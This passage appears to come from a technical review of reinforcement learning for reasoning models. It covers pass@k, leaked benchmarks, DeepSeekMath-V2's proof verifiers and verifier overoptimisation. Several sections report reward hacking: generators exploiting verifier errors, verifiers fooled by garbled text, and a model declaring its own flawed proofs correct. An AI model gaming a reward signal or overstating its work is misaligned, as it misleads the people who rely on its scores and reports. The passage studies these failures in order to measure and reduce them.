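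DeepSeek ran 10,400 steps with 512 answers each, about 5.3 million answers in all. On the 2024 AIME, an American contest for strong secondary-school students, the model's average score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and taking a majority vote among its answers brought it to 86.7%. The answers also became much longer and more often included checks of earlier steps or a second approach. Some of the gain came from extra room to write. Performance jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer to 65,536 tokens. (DeepSeek-R1 itself, the better-known model, went through several further stages, partly because R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese.)

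DeepSeek presents the longer, self-correcting answers as strategies the model developed on its own. Another possibility is that the base model could already produce such answers but rarely did.

### What the base model could already do

Suppose a base model solves each of 100 problems with probability 0.1. Its pass@1 is 10%, and its pass@64 is $1-0.9^{64}$, or about 99.9%. After training, it solves 60 of the problems every time and the other 40 never, so its pass@1 and pass@64 are both 60%. The trained model is clearly better for someone who wants a single answer, but the base model does better when each gets nine or more attempts. Training also hasn't made any new problem solvable, and the model can no longer solve 40 that it sometimes solved before.

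Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared Alibaba's Qwen2.5 (7 to 32 billion parameters) and Meta's Llama 3.1 (8 billion) with copies trained with GRPO on school and competition mathematics, using the same prompts for both. The trained models were better at $k=1$, but the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark as $k$ increased. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9% at $k=128$. The results for code and for problems with images were similar.

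In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell steadily. Changing the algorithm made little difference. With each of the six tested, the trained model's pass@1 remained more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256, so training had captured only part of what the base model could find with many attempts. Sampling 32 answers per question during training instead of 8 helped slightly, but the base model still solved more problems at large $k$.

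Yue and colleagues also tested a small model that DeepSeek had trained on solutions written by the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. This model beat its base model at every $k$, so pass@k can detect an expansion, which suggests that the measure itself doesn't explain the earlier results. The teacher's solutions gave the model much more new material than it would get from correct-or-incorrect verdicts on its own answers.

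*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the loss at large $k$ to problems that the base model solves only occasionally. Training shifts the model towards some kinds of solution and away from others, and on these problems only a rare solution worked. A company that plans to run hundreds of attempts and pick the best with unit tests might therefore be better off with the base model, or at least with less training.

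### Lucky guesses

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Random guessing would get a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts with probability $1-0.999^{1024}$, about 64%. A language model guesses better than that, since it can often rule out most of the numbers. A base model that scores well at $k=1024$ may therefore have solved fewer problems than it seems.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) make this objection in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. They propose a stricter measure that counts an attempt only if both the answer and the written reasoning are correct. There was too much reasoning to read by hand, so they had an 8-billion-parameter model judge each solution several times. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by a refined form of GRPO. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up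 as before, but on the stricter measure the trained model stayed clearly ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every $k$ up to 1,024.

The advantage was small on two easier benchmarks, and training brought no improvement on Minerva. Wen and colleagues attribute the Minerva result to the benchmark's many physics problems and free-form answers, since the training problems were all mathematics with whole-number answers.

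They also explain how an answer key can improve reasoning that it never examines. Let $p$ be the chance that the model reasons correctly, $\alpha$ the chance that correct reasoning ends in the right answer, and $\beta$ the chance that flawed reasoning does. With large groups, the expected advantages are

$$\frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}\ \text{ for correct reasoning, and }\ \frac{-p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}\ \text{ for flawed reasoning,}$$

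where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If correct reasoning reaches the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does, training favours it on average. But a particular bad shortcut that usually gives the right number still benefits, as Wen and colleagues concede. When they repeated the training themselves, the model came to answer most of the easy training questions correctly nearly every time, yet a substantial fraction of those answers still contained flawed reasoning.

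Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection that luck explains the base models' lead, and read some solutions by hand. They picked the AIME 2024 problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model had at least one sound solution for five of the six problems they could judge, and the trained model for four of six. This sample is tiny, but people checked the reasoning. Wen and colleagues' judge covers far more solutions. It makes mistakes, though they checked some of its verdicts by hand. It might also accept a trained model's tidy, explicit style more readily than a base model's rougher style, which would exaggerate the difference between them.

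Code offers a better test, because a wrong program will hardly ever pass a full set of unit tests by luck. The results conflict here too. Yue and colleagues found the same crossover on code as on mathematics. But according to Wen and colleagues, *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) reported gains at up to 1,024 attempts and a lasting lead on recent programming problems. Guessing can't explain the disagreement, so the training probably matters.

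### Longer training and harder problems

*ProRL* (2025) is the best-known attempt to show that better training removes the limit. Liu, Diao and colleagues suspected that earlier experiments had stayed within one domain, such as mathematics, and had stopped before the model could explore properly, so they trained for longer. According to Wen and colleagues, new reasoning patterns appeared, but *ProRL* also acknowledged a loss as measured by pass@k. The study therefore supports the claim that prolonged training can produce new reasoning patterns, but it does not refute Yue and colleagues' finding that training also causes losses.

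*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports both effects. Some problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, including problems from a benchmark not used for training. Chance could account for part of this. If the base model solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average, it has a 60% chance of failing all 256 attempts, and then a 40% chance of solving it at least once in another 256 without any training.

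The second experiment is more convincing. When training updated the weights only on the hardest problems, those with no correct answer in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on both benchmarks. Training on problems with higher success rates could lower pass@256, and the drop was larger for easier problems. On this account, the decline at large $k$ comes from overtraining on what the model can already do, and the average can fall despite real gains.

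GRPO learns nothing from a problem when every attempt fails, which happens most often on the hardest problems. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) identifies this as the reason standard training doesn't get past the base model's limits, and proposes a curriculum, a deliberate ordering of the training problems. AlphaProof's practice on easier variants of an olympiad problem served much the same purpose.

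*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers an explanation of how training a model on problems it can already solve can enable it to solve ones it couldn't before. Small gains in the reliability of each step compound over a long solution. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and the model gets each right with probability 0.7, independently of the others. A single attempt then succeeds with probability $0.7^{20}$, or 0.08%, and the chance that at least one of 64 attempts succeeds is only 5%. If training on shorter problems raises the probability for each step to 0.95, a single attempt succeeds 36% of the time, and at least one of 64 almost certainly does.

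This resolves a good part of the dispute. In the example, training has only made the model more reliable at steps the base model could already do, yet it can now solve whole problems that it practically couldn't before. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found a similar pattern in arithmetic, where training improved behaviour by changing the distribution of outputs and left the model's internal representations of reasoning errors unchanged. But the multiplication only helps with problems that break down into familiar steps, so it gives no reason to expect the model to come up with ideas it has never had.

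As Wen and colleagues note, most of this research uses models with no more than 32 billion parameters, because the training is expensive. Much larger runs might behave differently.

### New combinations of old skills

Combining familiar steps may be a skill in its own right. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* by having a model predict what a transformation does to a string of letters. For example, if $f$ reverses a word and $g$ removes its vowels, a model may know both and still fail to apply one after the other. They conclude that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine transformations it already knows, which they count as a new skill.

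*Select and Improve* (2026) found that whether reinforcement learning helped a model combine calculations depended on its earlier fine-tuning. The problems chain together several small calculations in a number system with finitely many elements, and the model has to carry each result into the next part. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on example solutions. Later reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts brought large improvements if those examples included some two-part chains, but none if they included only single calculations, even though the model could do every part. The paper notes the tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. The two results would be compatible if Yuan and colleagues' model sometimes managed a combination from the start and the other model practically never did, since GRPO can only strengthen what a model already does at least occasionally.

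Training on skills separately seems to be a poor substitute for training on them together. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained on individual mathematical skills often scored above 69% on each, but in almost all cases they failed on problems that needed two skills together. On problems that needed a new kind of strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improves the individual skills, while training on individual skills helps much less with combined tasks. Developers who want a model to carry out long procedures should therefore train it on them, although long procedures are harder to supervise.

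A model that learns to chain two operations and then manages five has achieved easy-to-hard generalisation, which is more than sharpening its answers to old problems. *OMEGA*'s near-zero scores mark the limit of the evidence. These experiments show models extending methods they have, and none shows reinforcement learning producing a new method from nothing. (Whether gains carry over to other kinds of task is a separate matter.)

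### Random rewards and leaked test questions

All of this assumes that the verdicts cause the higher score after training. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics, with both correct and worthless verdicts. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rewarding correct answers raised the model's score by 29.1 percentage points, while rewarding answers at random raised it by 21.4. The first version of the paper also reports gains of 24.1 points for rewarding wrong answers and 13.8 for rewarding only the right format.

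Random rewards push each answer up as often as down, so their effects should cancel out. Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping in GRPO. Once a token has become more than, say, 20% likelier than before, clipping blocks further upward pushes but still allows downward ones. If it has become more than 20% less likely, the reverse happens. But if a token already has a probability of 0.85, a 20% increase would take it to an impossible 1.02. It can never reach the upper limit, so clipping blocks only downward pushes, which leaves an upward bias. Random rewards can thus strengthen whatever the model was already likely to write. For Qwen2.5-Math, Shao and colleagues point to reasoning in Python-like code without running it, which rose from 65% of answers to over 90% and is associated with better results.

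The effect depends heavily on the model. Rewards that improved Qwen often had no effect on Llama 3 or on OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen had been trained on the test problems. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and still answered 53.6% of the problems correctly. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a benchmark released after the Qwen model, Qwen's rate of exact completions fell to zero. These results are hard to explain unless the MATH-500 problems and their solutions were in Qwen's training data.

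They then wrote a program that generates random arithmetic expressions, so that no model could have memorised the answers, and trained on expressions with 5 and 10 steps. Correct rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B steadily, until it exceeded the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards gave at most small, unstable gains, and inverted rewards soon ruined its performance. The gain from correct rewards can't have come from memorised answers, although beating 16 attempts is a weaker test than beating the hundreds that Yue and colleagues used.

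The experiment rules out one explanation, that Qwen is so good at mathematics that any training helps. It doesn't clearly separate memorisation from clipping, because the model's typical token on the long expressions had a probability of about 0.5, where the clipping limits apply in both directions and random rewards have little effect anyway. Wu and colleagues combine the two explanations, arguing that leaked solutions give the right answers a high probability, which clipping then amplifies. Later work hasn't settled how much each contributes. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) studied random rewards with training problems that its researchers believe Qwen had not seen, but leaked test problems matter most. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for the mechanism inside the network, but it counts questions as leaked if the model answered them wrongly before training and correctly afterwards,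 which assumes part of what it sets out to explain.

Some of the gain came from undoing the effect of a poor prompt format. Qwen's base models do much worse when the question comes in the official chat format. Wu and colleagues found that training in that format mostly brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B back to the score it reached without the format. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post by the *Spurious Rewards* researchers, reports that an irrelevant prompt improved the same model's MATH-500 result by 19.4% over the default prompt, without any training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model claimed to reason better should at least beat what ordinary prompting achieves without training.

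The results most open to doubt are large gains reported for Qwen2.5 on MATH-500 from very weak signals, such as a single training example or the model's own confidence. Wu and colleagues list several studies that report such gains, and note that the methods don't carry over to Llama or OLMo. Such a gain is poor evidence that the model learned anything from the signal if the study didn't include a run on random rewards for comparison.

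The leak also weakens the case against RLVR. Yue and colleagues relied mainly on Qwen2.5, and a base model that has memorised a solution will probably produce it if it gets enough attempts, which inflates its score at large $k$. Their Minerva result is safer, because the two Qwen models that Wu and colleagues tested could each complete only one of the 272 problems when given the first 60% of its text. The base models also overtook the trained ones in the Llama family, where there was little sign of a leak. In RLVR's favour, Wen and colleagues' most persuasive result comes from the 2025 AIME, which took place after the training data for their base model had been collected. DeepSeek's figures are harder to judge, because the 2024 AIME problems had been public for months when the company released the base model for R1-Zero, and Wu and colleagues did not audit that model.

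## Verifiers trained to judge whole solutions

Developers can't grade a proof with an answer key, because there is no final number to compare. For proofs written in ordinary prose rather than Lean, they can train a language model as the grader and use its grades as the reward. This verifier reads every step, but it makes mistakes, and training rewards the generator for any flawed proofs it accepts.

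### How DeepSeekMath-V2 learned to grade proofs

DeepSeek released a model of this kind in November 2025. For *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) collected 17,503 contest problems, had an existing DeepSeek model write proofs, and asked mathematical experts to score a random sample. The experts gave 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with minor errors or gaps, and 0 to a fundamentally flawed one. The verifier reads a problem and a proof, describes any faults and gives its own score. If its score is $s'$ and the experts' score is $s$, its reward is $1-|s'-s|$, provided it follows the required format.

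This reward has a loophole. A verifier that gives a bad proof 0 earns the full reward even if the fault it describes doesn't exist. The experts therefore also graded the verifier's written analyses, and DeepSeek trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the reported faults are real and justify the score. The verifier's reward is now multiplied by the meta-verifier's grade. On held-out proofs, the average grade of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores remained as accurate as before. (The meta-verifier awarded these grades itself, so the increase partly reflects how well the verifier had adapted to its own reward.)

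The generator also has to assess its own work. DeepSeek had noticed that a model asked to write a proof and check it in one go tended to declare the proof correct, even when the separate verifier easily found faults. So the generator writes a proof followed by an analysis of that proof, and its reward is

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1-|s'-s|)\,m$$

where $s$ is now the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ is the score the generator gives itself, and $m$ is the meta-verification grade for its analysis. Suppose the proof is worthless, so $s=0$. A generator that claims a perfect score gets nothing, while one that admits the failure and explains it properly gets 0.24. For a proof worth 0.5, an accurate assessment brings the reward to 0.62, and an overconfident one to 0.50 at most. Honesty pays, but a correct proof with an accurate assessment pays much more, since it earns 1.

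As the generator improves, its mistakes become subtler and people need longer to find them. DeepSeek therefore had the verifier analyse each new proof many times and the meta-verifier check every reported fault. If enough confirmed analyses agreed on the lowest score given, the proof got that score as its label. If the meta-verifier confirmed no faults, the proof got a score of 1. DeepSeek discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts, then trained a better verifier on the new labels. In the last two rounds, this procedure replaced human labelling. DeepSeek reports that the labels agreed well with expert judgments, though it gives no figures.

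Repeating the analysis helps a lot when the verifier detects a fault only occasionally. If one analysis has a 5% chance of detecting it, 64 independent analyses have a 96% chance of detecting it at least once. Repetition doesn't help if every analysis misses the fault. The procedure would then label the proof as correct, and the next verifier would learn to accept it.

The finished model both writes and checks proofs, and DeepSeek ran it in a large search loop for the hardest contest problems. The model wrote 64 proofs per problem and analysed each one 64 times. It then used the analyses to revise the best proofs, for up to 16 rounds or until a proof passed all 64 checks. Experts marked the highest-scoring proofs. The model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and four at the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad with partial credit on a fifth. Both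 results are gold-medal standard. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American contest for undergraduates, and the best human contestant scored 90.

These are strong results, and they were graded by people. DeepSeek's claim that the model beats GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on its own set of 91 problems rests on weaker evidence, because its final verifier graded those proofs and the generator had trained against that series of verifiers. All three contests took place before the release, the Putnam almost a year before, so the training data could have included some solutions. DeepSeek compared the finished model only with other systems, not with a copy trained without the meta-verifier or the relabelling, so it's hard to say how much the cycle of improving verifier and generator contributed.

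This loop relied on people, who scored the first proofs and the first analyses and helped label the harder proofs until the automatic procedure took over.

### A teacher that has seen the solution

Expert grades for written feedback are expensive, and *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026) proposes a way to do without them. An answer key can teach a verifier that a solution is wrong, but not where the error is. However, a model that can't find the error unaided often can when given a correct solution for comparison.

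One of their examples is a sequence that begins 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 2020, after which every term is the average of the previous 2020 terms. The task is to find the limit, rounded down. The generator took the plain average of the first 2020 terms and answered 1010. The correct answer is 1347, because the later starting terms stay in the averages longer and so count for more. Before further training, Qwen3-8B, an Alibaba model with 8 billion parameters, accepted the wrong solution when used as the verifier. After training, it rejected the solution and identified the mistaken assumption about the average.

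In this training, the same model acts as both teacher and student. The teacher $V^\star$ gets the problem $x$, the attempted solution $y$ and a reference solution $y^\star$. The student $V_\theta$ gets only the problem and the attempt. Training reduces

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\, D\big(V_\theta(\cdot \mid x,y)\,\big\|\,V^\star(\cdot \mid x,y,y^\star)\big)+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}(\theta)$$

where $D$ measures how much the two distributions of feedback differ, and the second term favours correct verdicts. The student learns from feedback it writes itself, with the teacher's probabilities as the target. Fine-tuning it on feedback written by the teacher brought no gain. Wu and Raghunathan suspect that a student trained that way goes astray as soon as its own wording departs from the teacher's.

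The trained verifier no longer needs the reference solutions, but its training depends on them. The teacher and student start from the same model, so the teacher's advantage comes from the reference solution in its prompt. These solutions are outside information, like the test results in Li and colleagues' theorem.

Wu and Raghunathan first tested the verifier in a search loop, where it criticised the generator's drafts for up to 20 rounds. On hard mathematics problems, which Qwen3-8B solved in fewer than 20% of attempts, the final success rate was 27.4% with the trained verifier and 20.6% with an untrained one. On the hardest problems, which Qwen3-8B had failed in all 32 attempts, the trained verifier raised the rate to 5.5%. Without a verifier, the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 scored 17.8% on the hard problems and 2.7% on the hardest, though it had only one attempt at each, while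 the smaller model could revise its draft 20 times.

The gains were larger on SciKnowEval, a set of questions from biology, chemistry, physics and materials science. On the hardest questions, success rose from 1.5% without verification to 21.0% with the trained verifier, compared with 2.1% with an untrained one. On the hard but not hardest questions, it rose from 11.5% to 42.4%. Wu and Raghunathan applied the same training recipe to the science questions, so this is evidence that the method works in a second domain, but it doesn't show whether a verifier trained on mathematics can judge chemistry.

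Better verdicts explain only part of the improvement. In one experiment on hard mathematics problems, the researchers replaced every verdict with the correct one, so that only the feedback differed. The generator scored 5.2 percentage points higher with feedback from an untrained verifier than when it was told only that it was wrong, and feedback from a trained verifier added another 3.2 points.

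The next experiment changed the generator's weights as well. Wu and Raghunathan took a generator that had stopped improving under ordinary RLVR and gave it what they call verifier-in-the-loop training, with the verifier held fixed. The generator wrote a solution, received feedback and revised, and was rewarded according to whether the final version matched an answer key. Its first attempts also improved, even though it could have relied on the verifier to catch errors in a careless first draft. Tested without the verifier, their accuracy rose from 36.7% to 47.7% on the hard problems and from 10.7% to 14.7% on the hardest, relative gains of 30% and 37%. The same number of extra steps of ordinary RLVR brought no gain.

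Most of the rise in first-attempt success didn't require the trained verifier. Averaged over both sets of problems, first-attempt success rose from 23.7% to 31.2% with that verifier, and to 29.8% when the generator criticised its own drafts without reference solutions. Practice at revising therefore seems to matter more for first attempts than the quality of the feedback. The trained verifier had a clearer advantage after 20 rounds of revision at test time, with 43.3% success against 39.4%. Even the version without reference solutions still used the answer key, so it was not a closed loop.

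A rise in first-attempt success could be due to sharpening. Comparing revision with independent attempts that use the same amount of compute gives better evidence that sharpening isn't the whole explanation. Revision did better for both the original generator and the one trained in the loop, which suggests that feedback leads to solutions the generator would seldom reach by trying again. It did not do better for the generator trained only with RLVR, which had never learned to use feedback. Wu and Raghunathan hope to alternate between improving the verifier and improving the generator, but they ran only one round of training in the loop, so it is still unknown whether the gains would accumulate.

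### Practice at judging

If practice with feedback improves first attempts, practice at judging alone might too. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, using three small versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They trained one copy of each to solve mathematics problems and another only to judge whether its own solutions were correct. The second copy still wrote the solutions it judged, but it earned no reward for solving problems. Both kinds of training used GRPO for 1,000 steps on the same problems. Both also took their rewards from an answer key, so the models were again learning from outside information.

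They also tried alternating between the two kinds of training. The table gives each model's average accuracy, in per cent, at solving problems from six mathematics benchmarks.

| Parameters | Trained to solve | Trained to judge | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2 | 21.7 | 22.7 |
| 3 billion | 28.5 | 29.5 | 29.4 |
| 7 billion | 38.9 | 38.4 | 40.3 |

Training a model only to judge thus made it about as good at solving as training it to solve. Its answers were also shorter, with the largest model using about a quarter of the tokens. Chen, Wang and colleagues attribute this to better-timed checks. To test the idea, they gave models half-finished solutions containing deliberate mistakes, and the models trained to judge recovered more often. Mixing the two tasks within each training step was less effective than alternating between them, with averages of 21.1%, 28.5% and 37.2%.

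The reverse effect was weaker. Training the smallest model to solve problems hardly improved its judgment of another model's solutions, from 45.6% to 46.0%, while training it to judge raised the score to 62.3%. In the largest model this asymmetry almost disappeared, with scores of 68.8% after training to solve and 69.5% after training to judge. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but the asymmetry may not hold for much larger ones.

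A more basic reason for caution is that the models trained to solve were a fairly weak baseline. The 7-billion-parameter one reached 70.9% on MATH-500, whereas Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, trained the base version of the same model against answer keys and got 80.0%. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the two studies differ in their training problems and other details. Still, a better-tuned run might have beaten the judging model easily. Qwen2.5 is also the model family with the leaked MATH-500 problems, and Chen, Wang and colleagues don't report a run with random correctness labels. The alternating schedule looks promising, but it needs to be tested against stronger solving runs, on problems the models can't have seen.

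### When the score rises and quality falls

A verifier can grade accurately on a fixed test set and still fail once a generator trains against it. Training pushes the generator toward outputs that the verifier scores highly. At first these are mostly better answers, but over time they increasingly include answers that the verifier overrates.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They studied reward models, which are verifiers trained to give each answer a single score for how much people would like it. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller proxy models on its preference labels, then optimised the generator against a proxy and tracked the gold score. The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score peaked and then fell.

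For a search loop that keeps the best of $n$ answers, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the selected outputs have moved from the generator's original ones. The peak is at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. With made-up values of $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, quality peaks when the verifier picks from about 150 answers, and giving it more to choose from makes the result worse. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with $\log d$ in place of the last $d$. Larger proxies and more training data raised the peak, but didn't remove the decline.

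Random error alone doesn't explain the decline, because independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy would make the gains smaller than the scores suggest but would never reverse them. A more plausible cause is that optimisation leads the generator to unfamiliar kinds of answer, which the proxy scores less accurately. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports that later researchers found the same rise and fall in methods that train on preferences directly, without a separate reward model.

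Huang and colleagues found that training a generator with a more accurate verifier can produce worse results. A program first compares the generator's answer with the answer key, and a language model then rechecks the answers the program rejects, in case a correct one was written differently. Fine-tuning a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier raised the share of these correct answers it recognised from 49% to 62% and made its acceptances more reliable. The generator trained with it averaged 55.6% on six benchmarks at its best, compared with 57.3% with the original verifier and 55.0% with the program alone. After about 450 training iterations, the fine-tuned verifier's rewards diverged from the judgments of GPT-4o, which served as the reference, and the reference score then dropped.

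In separate tests, Huang and colleagues found that empty characters or garbled text could fool every verifier that wrote out its reasoning. Verifiers that returned only a verdict were harder to fool, and a training run with one of them showed no sign that the model had exploited it. Developers should therefore test a verifier on answers designed to fool it, rather than rely on its accuracy on ordinary answers.

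Grading open-ended answers leaves more room for error. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) studies verifiers that check medical answers against a list of criteria. These verifiers were general language models given instructions, not models trained to grade, but the pattern is the same. With GPT-4o-mini as verifier, the score kept rising while quality on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, peaked at step 200 and lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Among criteria that the verifier had newly marked as met, the share that three stronger judges unanimously rejected grew from 39% to 65%. A typical error was to accept an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion.

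With a stronger verifier, HealthBench results improved until the end of training, and the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21%. Judges who used the list preferred the trained model, but judges who rated without it preferred the original. Training had made the answers more complete, but less accurate and less concise. Even a perfect verifier would not correct for important qualities that the list leaves out.

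The outcome can be much worse than losing a quarter of the gain. In a small experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), the share of answers that the verifier accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. This is an extreme case, since more than half of the accepted answers were already wrong before this training began. Training with an imperfect verifier can still improve the generator. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) reports 150-step runs in which an exact verifier scored every answer but was not used in training. When a deliberately weakened verifier supplied the rewards, the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667, although the weakened verifier put it at 0.940. When a language model judged the answers instead, the true score rose to 0.865. The outcome depends largely on whether the generator can find and exploit the verifier's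 errors.

### Does retraining the verifier help?

The obvious remedy is to collect the generator's latest outputs, label them and retrain the verifier on them. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, did this for four rounds with small models, again using a larger gold model in place of human labellers. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round, as each new verifier learned to grade the outputs its predecessor had overrated. But most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained after the fourth with every method they used.

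Verifiers trained on the labels from all rounds did far better than those trained only on labels from the latest round. Restarting the generator from its original weights each round was the safest choice, because a generator that carried on from the previous round often failed to recover from early over-optimisation. However, restarting also discards whatever the generator had properly learned.

Retraining therefore reduces the problem, but did not remove it within four rounds. Quality was higher after retraining than before, so retraining does more than delay the problem, but a developer who keeps optimising will have to keep retraining. Wolf and colleagues' verifier also received new labels from the gold model in every round, and in practice people would have to do that labelling. DeepSeek's automatic relabelling avoids that work, but in its last two rounds the labels came from the same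 family of models they were meant to correct. The experts' marks for the contest proofs suggest that DeepSeek's generator had not learned to seriously exploit its verifier. A more direct test would have experts mark a sample of proofs after every round, to see whether the gap between their scores and the verifier's was growing.

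## Models that judge their own answers

DeepSeek first trained its verifier on experts' scores, then used it to do the labelling. In a cheaper loop, the generator writes several answers to each problem, judges them itself and trains on those it accepts, without experts or an answer key. This can only work if the model is better at recognising good answers than at producing them.

### Measuring the gap

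*Mind the Gap* turns that condition into a number. Let $J(f)$ be the average score of a generator $f$, for example the share of its answers that are right. A verifier $g$ grades each answer, and a rule $w$ converts the grade $\hat u_g$ into a weight, such as 1 for grades above a threshold and 0 for the rest. The generation–verification gap is the score of the reweighted answers minus the score of the original ones:

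$$\operatorname{gap}(f,g) = J\big(f[w(\hat u_g)]\big) - J(f)$$

When a model judges its own answers, the generator $f$ and the verifier $g$ are the same model. If 30% of all its answers are right and 63% of the ones it accepts are right, the gap is 33 points. Training on the accepted answers teaches the model to produce answers like them without the filter, so one round should raise its score by about the size of the gap, minus any improvement that training fails to carry over.

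A model that is already right 99% of the time can't have a gap of more than one point, however well it judges its answers. The researchers therefore also calculate a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each problem by the largest improvement possible. In the example, that is 33 points out of a possible 70, or 0.47.

They measured both gaps in base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, using 128 answers per question and one verdict per answer. On school and competition mathematics, the smallest models had no gap or a negative one with nearly every way of asking for a verdict, even though they solved some of the problems. When models explained their judgment and then gave a score from 1 to 10, the relative gap grew steadily with the computation used in pre-training, but the absolute gap showed no such trend. The models judged leniently, and their most common score was 10.

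The researchers also had one model judge another's answers. A stronger verifier widened the gap and a stronger generator narrowed it, presumably because a better generator's mistakes are harder to spot. This poses a difficulty for a self-judging loop, because its verifier has to keep up with an improving generator.

The type of task matters as much as the size of the model. Even when answers are easy to check in principle, a particular model may not be able to check them. On 4 × 4 sudoku, only models with at least 70 billion parameters had a substantial gap. Qwen2-72B solved 8.8% of the grids, and filtering raised this by 17 points, but smaller models in the same family gained nothing.

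### Facts a model can recognise but not recall

On factual trivia, *Mind the Gap* found almost no gap at any model size. Qwen2-72B answered 41% of the questions correctly, and filtering added less than 0.3 points. The researchers attribute this to a model needing the same knowledge to check a fact as to state it.

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) found that models can be better at confirming facts than at supplying them, but mainly while their knowledge of those facts is incomplete. They invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and fine-tuned eight open models on ten differently worded statements of each. The models learned to confirm a fact before they could supply it. When the models were then trained on unrelated facts, their ability to supply the old ones collapsed, while their ability to confirm them declined more slowly.

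Commercial models showed a similar pattern with share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. When very little had been written about a value, they could neither produce it nor recognise it as correct. With somewhat more coverage they could recognise it but not produce it, and with plenty they could do both.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Davidson and colleagues mostly gave the model a candidate answer and asked whether it was true. In a self-judging loop, the model judges only answers it has written itself, so the loop can't use facts that the model recognises but never states.

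Davidson and colleagues also changed some of the facts and trained the models on the new versions. The models then gave the new answer when asked, but accepted both the new and the old answers as correct. A loop with such a verifier would not reject outdated answers.

### The same verifier on an easy and a hard problem

Suppose a verifier accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. If the generator is right with probability $p$, the share of accepted answers that are right is

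$$\frac{0.8\,p}{0.8\,p + 0.2\,(1-p)}$$

When the generator is right 30% of the time, a verifier that accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones will accept 240 right answers and 140 wrong ones out of every 1,000. About 63% of the accepted answers are right, which makes them useful training data. On a hard problem where the generator is right only 1% of the time, the same verifier accepts 8 right answers and 198 wrong ones, so only 4% of the accepted answers are right. To get back to 63%, it would have to accept right answers about 170 times as often as wrong ones, instead of four times as often.

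Filtering once raises the share of correct answers from 1% to 4%, and repeating the filter helps further only if the verifier's errors vary between passes. If the errors were independent each time, four passes would raise the share from 1% to 72%. But if the verifier always accepts the same 20% of wrong answers and rejects the same 20% of right ones, the second pass removes nothing and the share stays at 4%.

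### Sharpening as a theory of self-improvement

Li and colleagues' theorem implies that a closed loop can't add information about the task to the weights. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, start from the same point and argue that a model can still improve, because its weights contain knowledge that is hard to get out. They define sharpening as any process that moves a model towards the answers with the highest self-reward, a score $r_{\text{self}}$ computed from the original model alone:

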